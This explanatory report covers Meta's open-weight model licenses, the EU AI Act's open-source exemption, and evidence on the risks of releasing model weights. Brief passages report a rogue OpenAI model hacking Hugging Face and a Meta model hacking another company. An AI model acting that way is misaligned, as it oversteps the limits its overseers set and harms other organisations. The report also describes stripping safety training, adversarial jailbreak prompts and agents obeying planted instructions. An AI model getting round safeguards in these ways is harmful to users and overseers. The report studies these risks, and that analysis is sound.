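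The label also has some legal value in the EU. The AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires companies that offer general-purpose AI models to write technical documentation for regulators and give information to businesses that build on the models. Article 53 exempts developers from both duties if they release the model under a free and open-source license that lets people use, modify and distribute it, and publish its weights and details of its architecture and use. They must still have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training data.

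Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a license does not count as free and open-source if it allows only research, restricts use above a certain number of users, or requires a separate commercial license for particular uses. Llama 2's 700-million-user threshold is the kind of term these guidelines exclude. The Commission is less strict than the OSI about safety restrictions and accepts narrow, proportionate limits on uses that would seriously endanger the public. The guidelines are the Commission's interpretation of the law, and EU courts could disagree.

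The exemption does not cover models with "systemic risk", whatever their license. The Act presumes that a model belongs to this category if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. By a standard rule of thumb, training takes about six calculations per parameter per token, so training the 70B version of Llama 2 on 2 trillion tokens took about 8.4 × 10²³, less than a tenth of the threshold. Meta put the figure for the largest Llama 3.1 model at 3.8 × 10²⁵, so that model would have been outside the exemption.

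So the label saves developers of smaller models some paperwork but doesn't exempt anyone from the Act as a whole. The benefit is modest, but it gives companies a financial reason to care about a definition that the OSI could previously defend only by objecting.

### Meta's two licenses of 2026

In August 2026, Meta released one model under the kind of license the OSI had asked for. Muse Glimmer, a 30B model small enough to run on a personal computer, came out under Apache 2.0, according to Hugging Face (2026). The OSI approved that license long ago. It has no user threshold, no list of forbidden uses and no rule about training other models, and its copyright permission is irrevocable. Someone who files a patent suit over the model can lose the patent rights it grants, whereas the Llama 2 license ends entirely in such a case. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Muse Glimmer*, called the new terms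 "a step up from the janky Llama licenses of old".

An open-source license does not by itself make Glimmer open source under the OSI's AI definition, which also requires code and information about the training data. SiliconANGLE's *Meta releases open-source Muse Glimmer model with 30B parameters* (2026) reports that Meta trained Glimmer on data from its larger Muse Spark models. Those models were private at the time, so outsiders would have struggled to make an equivalent dataset.

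Two months later, Meta released the weights of a much larger model, Muse Spark Open, under terms closer to Llama's. The model has 816 billion parameters and uses 42 billion of them for each token. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes the new Muse Model License as having "limited commercial terms" that let many developers use the model for free.

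Developers can adapt Muse Spark Open or build it into their own software for free. But Riley (2026) reports in *Meta releases 816B-parameter Muse Spark Open for coding and agent work* that companies that sell hosted access to the model need a separate agreement with Meta once their gross revenue passes $20 million over 12 months. The license also bars military and critical infrastructure uses and requires products to carry a "Built with Muse Spark Open" label.

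In *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert (2026) puts the threshold at $20 million a month, twelve times Riley's figure. Riley's figure seems more likely, because it matches a rule that the Chinese company Moonshot AI had recently set for hosts of its Kimi K3 model. Moonshot's license also has a figure of $20 million a month, but for displaying the model's name, and the two would be easy to mix up.

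| | Llama 2 (2023) | Llama 4 (2025) | Muse Glimmer (2026) | Muse Spark Open (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who needs a separate agreement | Firms above 700 million monthly users at release | Firms above 700 million monthly users at release | Nobody | Hosting companies above $20 million in revenue over 12 months |
| Training other models on its output | Forbidden | Allowed if the new model's name starts with "Llama" | Allowed | Unclear |
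| Forbidden uses | List in a separate policy | List in a separate policy | None in the license | Include military and critical infrastructure |
| Credit | Notice in a text file | Notice and "Built with Llama" | License copy and existing notices | "Built with Muse Spark Open" |

Llama 2's threshold applied to a few very large companies, most of which could train their own models. The new one applies to businesses that make money by running other people's models, and $20 million is not much revenue for a cloud company. It also appears to apply at any time rather than on one date, so a small host that grows from $5 million to $25 million in revenue would have to negotiate with Meta. Lambert writes that other developers use such terms to get a share of the hosts' income.

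Lambert thinks the license could slow the model's adoption. The terms also cover the model's output, so it is unclear whether developers can safely train other models on it. But Lambert expects many people to ignore the license and Meta to pursue only the worst violations. Almost nobody had complied with the "Built with" rules for earlier models, and no court has tested the new license.

Meta now calls both Muse Spark Open and Muse Glimmer "open-weight". This is accurate for Muse Spark Open, which has a restrictive license, and it avoids the OSI's complaint about Llama. Muse Glimmer's license is open source, so Meta could use that term for it. But Meta hasn't entirely stopped using "open source" for models with restrictive licenses. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026), written by a team at Meta, recommends Muse Spark Open as "a top open source choice for safety".

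## Whether releasing the weights was dangerous

Meta's name for its license did not affect what a criminal could do with the model. In 2023, both sides of the debate over the danger agreed that nobody could take back released weights. They disagreed about how much harm would follow, and for a long time neither side had much data.

### The case against release

Critics first point out that a release is permanent. If a developer later learns that its model is good at something dangerous, the developer cannot recall the copies, see how people use them or make anyone install a safer version.

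That leaves only the safeguards in the weights themselves. Researchers have repeatedly shown that people with a model's weights can remove its safety training at little cost. The refusals Meta trained into Llama 2-Chat therefore hold back casual users much more than determined ones.

If all this is right, a developer has to judge the risk correctly before release, because it can't reverse the decision later. But the argument covers only the loss of control, so the harm people might do with the model has to be judged separately. The argument is a much stronger reason to withhold a model that could help someone make a weapon than one that can do little more than write emails.

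### The case for release

When Meta released Llama 2, it said of its open approach, "we believe it's safer". Meta reasoned that a generation of developers and researchers could stress test the models, and that its own teams could learn from their findings and fix vulnerabilities.

In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), Zou and colleagues tested open models derived from LLaMA and found prompts that defeated safety training. Many of the same prompts also worked on ChatGPT and other closed chatbots. The researchers needed weights to find the flaw, and companies that had never released weights learned that their own products shared it.

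Developers can fix a bug in an ordinary program by correcting the faulty lines and sending out an update. Flaws in a language model are harder to fix because there are no faulty lines to correct. OpenAI could at least block the published prompts on its own service, but Meta could only train a better model and hope that people switched to it.

In a July 2024 essay, Zuckerberg argued that openness would also protect people from deliberate misuse. If everyone had models of a similar generation, governments and large institutions could use their greater computing power to "check bad actors with less compute". Hamza Tariq Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk, replied in Time that "not all 'large actors' are benevolent" and that authoritarian states would probably use models like Llama to hold on to power.

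Zuckerberg's argument is stronger for some threats than for others. A bank with a strong model can look for holes in its own software before thieves do. It is much less clear how a hospital's computing power would stop an epidemic, since vaccines take months to make and distribute even if someone designs them quickly.

The other benefits are easier to establish. Researchers who study how a model works internally need its weights, because an API gives them only the model's output text. Small companies can build on a model they couldn't afford to train. These are good reasons to release a model, but they have to be weighed against whatever harm the release adds.

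### Marginal risk

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) tried to make that harm measurable in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. They asked about marginal risk, the harm a released model adds beyond what people could already do with tools such as search engines and closed chatbots.

Their framework has six steps. An analyst identifies a specific threat, then works out how large it is without open models and how well existing defences deal with it. The analyst then assesses the evidence that open models make the threat worse, considers how easy it would be to defend against the added risk, and states their assumptions. The researchers scored earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found that most had skipped several.

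In a 2024 experiment with 101 people, Heiding and colleagues found that 54% of recipients clicked a link in personalised phishing emails that AI had researched and written, compared with 12% for generic phishing emails. Emails by human experts also got 54%, so AI mainly made the work cheaper. The AI models were GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are not available to download. For phishing, the marginal risk of an open model comes only from scammers who can't get the same help elsewhere, for example because a company has closed their accounts.

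Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk low for one kind of hacking, the automated search for software vulnerabilities, because defenders could use the same tools. They thought the risk was already substantial for fake sexual images of real people, which users were making with open image models. For most other threats, they found the research too incomplete to judge the marginal risk.

The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the Commerce Department, took the same approach in its July 2024 report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*. President Biden had ordered the study in October 2023. The NTIA concluded that the evidence neither justified restricting open weights at that time nor ruled out restricting them later. It recommended that the government collect and evaluate evidence on risks and be ready to act.

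The weakness of marginal risk is that the baseline moves with each release. Each developer can point to the last release and say that its own model adds little. Suppose ten releases in a row each make some attack 7% more likely to succeed than before. Each increase looks minor, but together they nearly double the attacker's chances. Marginal risk is still the right measure for a single release, but a government can't use it to judge whether the whole series was a good idea.

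### The warnings of 2023 and the record since

As the LLaMA leak spread, the security researcher Jeffrey Ladish wrote on Twitter, "Get ready for loads of personalized spam and phishing attempts." Three months later, Blumenthal and Hawley also warned of fraud, malware, privacy violations and harassment.

Public statistics don't show the wave that Ladish expected. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center received about 300,000 phishing complaints in 2022, the year before the leak, and about 193,000 in 2024. Reported losses from all internet crime rose over the same period, from $10.3 billion to $16.6 billion. We can't infer much about LLaMA from either trend, because most people who get a phishing email never report it, better-written emails could be fewer and more costly, and complaints don't show which model, if any, wrote the message.

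Investigators have still documented a number of cases involving Llama models:

- Reuters reported in November 2024 that Chinese researchers, some at institutes of the People's Liberation Army, had adapted LLaMA 13B into a military intelligence tool called ChatBIT. Meta said this use was unauthorised.
- In February 2025 OpenAI described a tool for monitoring anti-China protests on Western social media, apparently built in China and based at least partly on Llama. OpenAI found out because one of the developers had used ChatGPT to fix the code.
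- Recorded Future, a security company, reported in September 2025 that a Russian propaganda network known as CopyCop was writing articles with uncensored versions of Llama 3 on its own servers. The network had set up at least 200 new fake news sites since March.

The CopyCop propaganda network comes closest to what the critics predicted. It had earlier used OpenAI's models, then moved to running models on its own servers. It was already publishing propaganda in bulk before the move, so it is hard to tell from the number of articles how much harm the move added. The network mainly gained security, since no company could now cut it off or read its prompts.

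Evidence on sexual abuse material is patchier. In 2025 the security firm UpGuard looked for misconfigured servers running llama.cpp, the program that first let people run LLaMA on laptops, and found about 400. Some were leaking users' prompts. Of the 108 role-play scenarios in the leaked text, five involved children. llama.cpp runs many companies' models, so these servers weren't necessarily running Llama, and UpGuard could only see misconfigured ones.

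Any list of AI misuse incidents probably under-represents open models, by an unknown amount. OpenAI and Anthropic publish reports about criminals they catch on their own services, but nobody can write equivalent reports for downloaded weights. The best-known case of AI-assisted espionage, in which a Chinese state group used Claude against about 30 organisations in 2025, is public because Anthropic had the logs.

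The strong version of the 2023 warnings, that LLaMA would cause a visible surge in crime, did not come true. The weaker version was borne out when propagandists and security services used the models in ways the license forbade, and Meta could do nothing about it. There is no good estimate of Llama's effect on fraud and malware, which worried the senators most.

### Tests of newer models

LLaMA was too weak for its release to show whether releasing the weights of models that might help with weapons is dangerous. Researchers have since tried to measure that risk directly.

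Before OpenAI released its gpt-oss models in August 2025, its researchers made the most dangerous versions they could, one for biology and one for hacking. Wallace and colleagues (2025) report in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that both versions did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below its "High" risk level. Compared with open models already available, gpt-oss slightly increased what people could do in biology but did not substantially raise the maximum capability. The test properly measures marginal risk and assumes that safeguards will be removed. But OpenAI designed and ran it, and the release of gpt-oss depended on the result.

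Scores on biology questions may also overstate what a beginner can do in a laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which 153 novices spent eight weeks attempting laboratory tasks of the kind needed to work with viruses. One group could use leading language models and the other only the internet. Only 5.2% of the AI group completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of the internet-only group. The AI group did somewhat better at most individual steps. In cell culture, for instance, 68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet-only group, a difference just short of statistical significance.

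The trial is reassuring about the models of mid-2025. However, so few people finished in either group that it could have missed a moderate effect, and it did not test trained biologists or later models.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, put the leading open-weight models less than a year behind the best closed ones. It also said that several companies had added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices making biological weapons. So if a closed model needs monitoring and filters to be safe, an open model of about the same ability may arrive within a year, and its developer can't impose either safeguard.

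Developers might make open weights safer by leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues removed text about biological threats from the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. This filtering withstood much longer attempts to retrain the models than ordinary safety training does, and the models did no worse on other subjects. They could still use dangerous information supplied in a prompt, and a much larger model might work out some of what its developers had left out.

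### Chinese models and the attack on Hugging Face

By 2026, an American company could no longer keep strong open models off the internet by withholding its own weights, because Chinese developers were releasing such models. Lambert counted more than 20 Chinese open-weight models that would have been better than the best Western one if Meta and the start-up Reflection had not released their models that October.

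In September 2025, the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested DeepSeek's models. When testers used a common trick for getting round refusals, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on the DeepSeek model were also 12 times as likely as those built on American models to obey malicious instructions planted in the material they read. This matters most to honest users, who could lose data to an attacker. The difference in refusals matters less than it seems for open weights, since people can strip the refusals out of an American open model too.

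There is also a dispute about how Chinese companies built their models. The Trump administration has promised to crack down on distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's output, and Anthropic has accused DeepSeek of it. Zuckerberg took the other side in an August 2026 essay, where he wanted to protect "the principle that you can learn from anything you can observe", according to ABC News' *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes open-source approach on AI as Meta releases latest model* (2026). The Llama 2 license had forbidden others to train models on Llama's output in this way. Nolan (2026) reports in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* that he also opposed restrictions on foreign open models and wanted Washington to remove hurdles for American ones.

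Supporters of open weights got their best example that summer, when a rogue OpenAI model hacked Hugging Face. Hugging Face said in July that it had defended itself with a Chinese open-weight model because closed models restrict cybersecurity work. BNN Bloomberg's *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* (2026) links such incidents to businesses' growing interest in open models.

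In this incident, keeping the weights private did not prevent OpenAI's model from doing harm, and safeguards meant to stop attackers hindered a defender. This is only one case, however. A closed developer could avoid hindering defenders by giving security teams a less restricted version, and the same Chinese model is also available to people who want to break into Hugging Face.

### What Meta did with its own later models

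Meta's own decisions are some of the best evidence of what it believed about the risk. Zuckerberg had never promised to open everything. In a 2024 podcast, quoted by Dataconomy a year later, he said that if a model's abilities changed qualitatively and "we feel like it's not responsible to open source it, then we won't". In July 2025 he wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". Engadget's *Is Mark Zuckerberg flip flopping on open source AI?* interpreted this as preparation for keeping Meta's most advanced models less open.

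| Model | Date | Weights at launch | What Meta reported about risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark | April 2026 | Closed | Probably "high risk" in chemistry and biology before safeguards |
| Muse Glimmer | August 2026 | Open | "Moderate or lower" in chemistry and biology |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | September 2026 | Closed, with a release undecided | |
| Muse Wonder | 12 October 2026 | Closed | |
| Muse Spark Open | 15 October 2026 | Open | Met the thresholds for release after extra safety training |

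Muse Spark, the first major model from Meta's new superintelligence laboratory, had a closed release, which The Next Web's *Meta’s Muse Spark is here* (2026) called a break with Llama. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, later said the reason was safety. According to telecomlive.in's *Meta’s highest paid employee Alexandr Wang ‘admits’ the company’s previous AI policy*, he told Bloomberg that the model had "triggered some high risk areas" early in its training, above all in biology.

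Meta's published assessment supports Wang. The *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* found that the model's chemical and biological abilities probably reached "high risk" before safeguards. Under Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, a model is high risk if it could contribute substantially to one of a set of catastrophic scenarios. Meta may still release such a model once it has added safeguards and checked that they reduce the risk to "moderate or lower". The chief AI officer or the director of alignment and risk makes the decision.

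These rules can give different answers for open and closed releases of the same model. In July 2026, Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* listed safeguards that included refusals, ways to deter persistent abusers, and analysis of users' activity over long periods. Only the refusals are in the weights, so Meta loses the other safeguards when people run the model on their own machines.

According to the same report, Muse Spark 1.1 scored 52.0% on a test of practical virology problems, about level with OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Expert virologists had averaged around 22%. In hacking, it solved 92.9% of one set of exercises, up from 65.4% for the previous version, but scored only 0.5% on a set of harder, more realistic scenarios, where GPT-5.5 reached 26.0%. Meta could not rule out high risk in either field before safeguards.

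Even so, Zuckerberg announced in August that Meta would open the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2. In an essay, he argued that the greatest danger was control of AI by a few companies, governments or the AI itself. Chan and Ortutay (2026) reported in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* that the essay came out days after a Meta model had hacked another company. Platformer objected that Zuckerberg was redefining AI safety as a matter of who holds power, when the more urgent problem was whether anyone could control these systems. The objection is fair, because releasing a model widely does not make it easier to control.

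Zuckerberg also promised that Meta's independent board would approve the safety criteria for releases and review whether models met them, according to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026). Meta's announcement of Muse Spark Open two months later does not mention the board. In it, Meta says it gave the model extra safety training because of the particular risks of open weights, and that the model met the framework's thresholds for release. Lambert thinks the model is Muse Spark 1.2 with that extra training, which lowered its score on a general index of ability by about one point.

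Meta withheld the model's weights in April but released them in October. The extra training may have made the model safe enough to release, which is the only explanation Meta gave. Alternatively, the marginal risk may have fallen because stronger Chinese models, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, had come out in July and August. Meta's framework allows for this second explanation because it measures how much help a model gives and compares that with similar models. However, a general index is a poor guide to Kimi K3's capabilities in virology.

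Three days before releasing Muse Spark Open, Meta had launched a better model, Muse Wonder, through its API and its coding product. Constantin (2026) noted in *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier* that Meta had not said whether it would publish the weights. Kitson (2026) then reported in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* that Meta wanted to keep the model proprietary. Wang said this was because Meta generally does not open its most advanced technology, for reasons of security and performance.

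"Performance" could mean that stronger models are more dangerous, or that they are worth more money. Meta sells access to Muse Wonder, so it now has the commercial reason for secrecy that Zuckerberg used to say it lacked. In September he had called it "quite dangerous" for laboratories to train advanced models and not release them, though he acknowledged that not all of Meta's own work was open. These two positions are consistent only if releasing a model can mean offering it as a product, a point The Next Web's *Zuckerberg tells Sources labs holding back AI models is ‘quite dangerous’* made about Meta's personal agent.

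Meta has published less about how it tests for tampering. In its 2025 preparedness report for Code World Model, an earlier open-weight release, Meta assumed that malicious users would not be experts in developing language models. It therefore did not test what they could do by retraining the model. That assumption is weak for a public release, because one expert can retrain the model and share the result. When Muse Spark Open came out, Meta promised a full evaluation report soon. The most useful part of that report would be a test of the model with its safety training removed.
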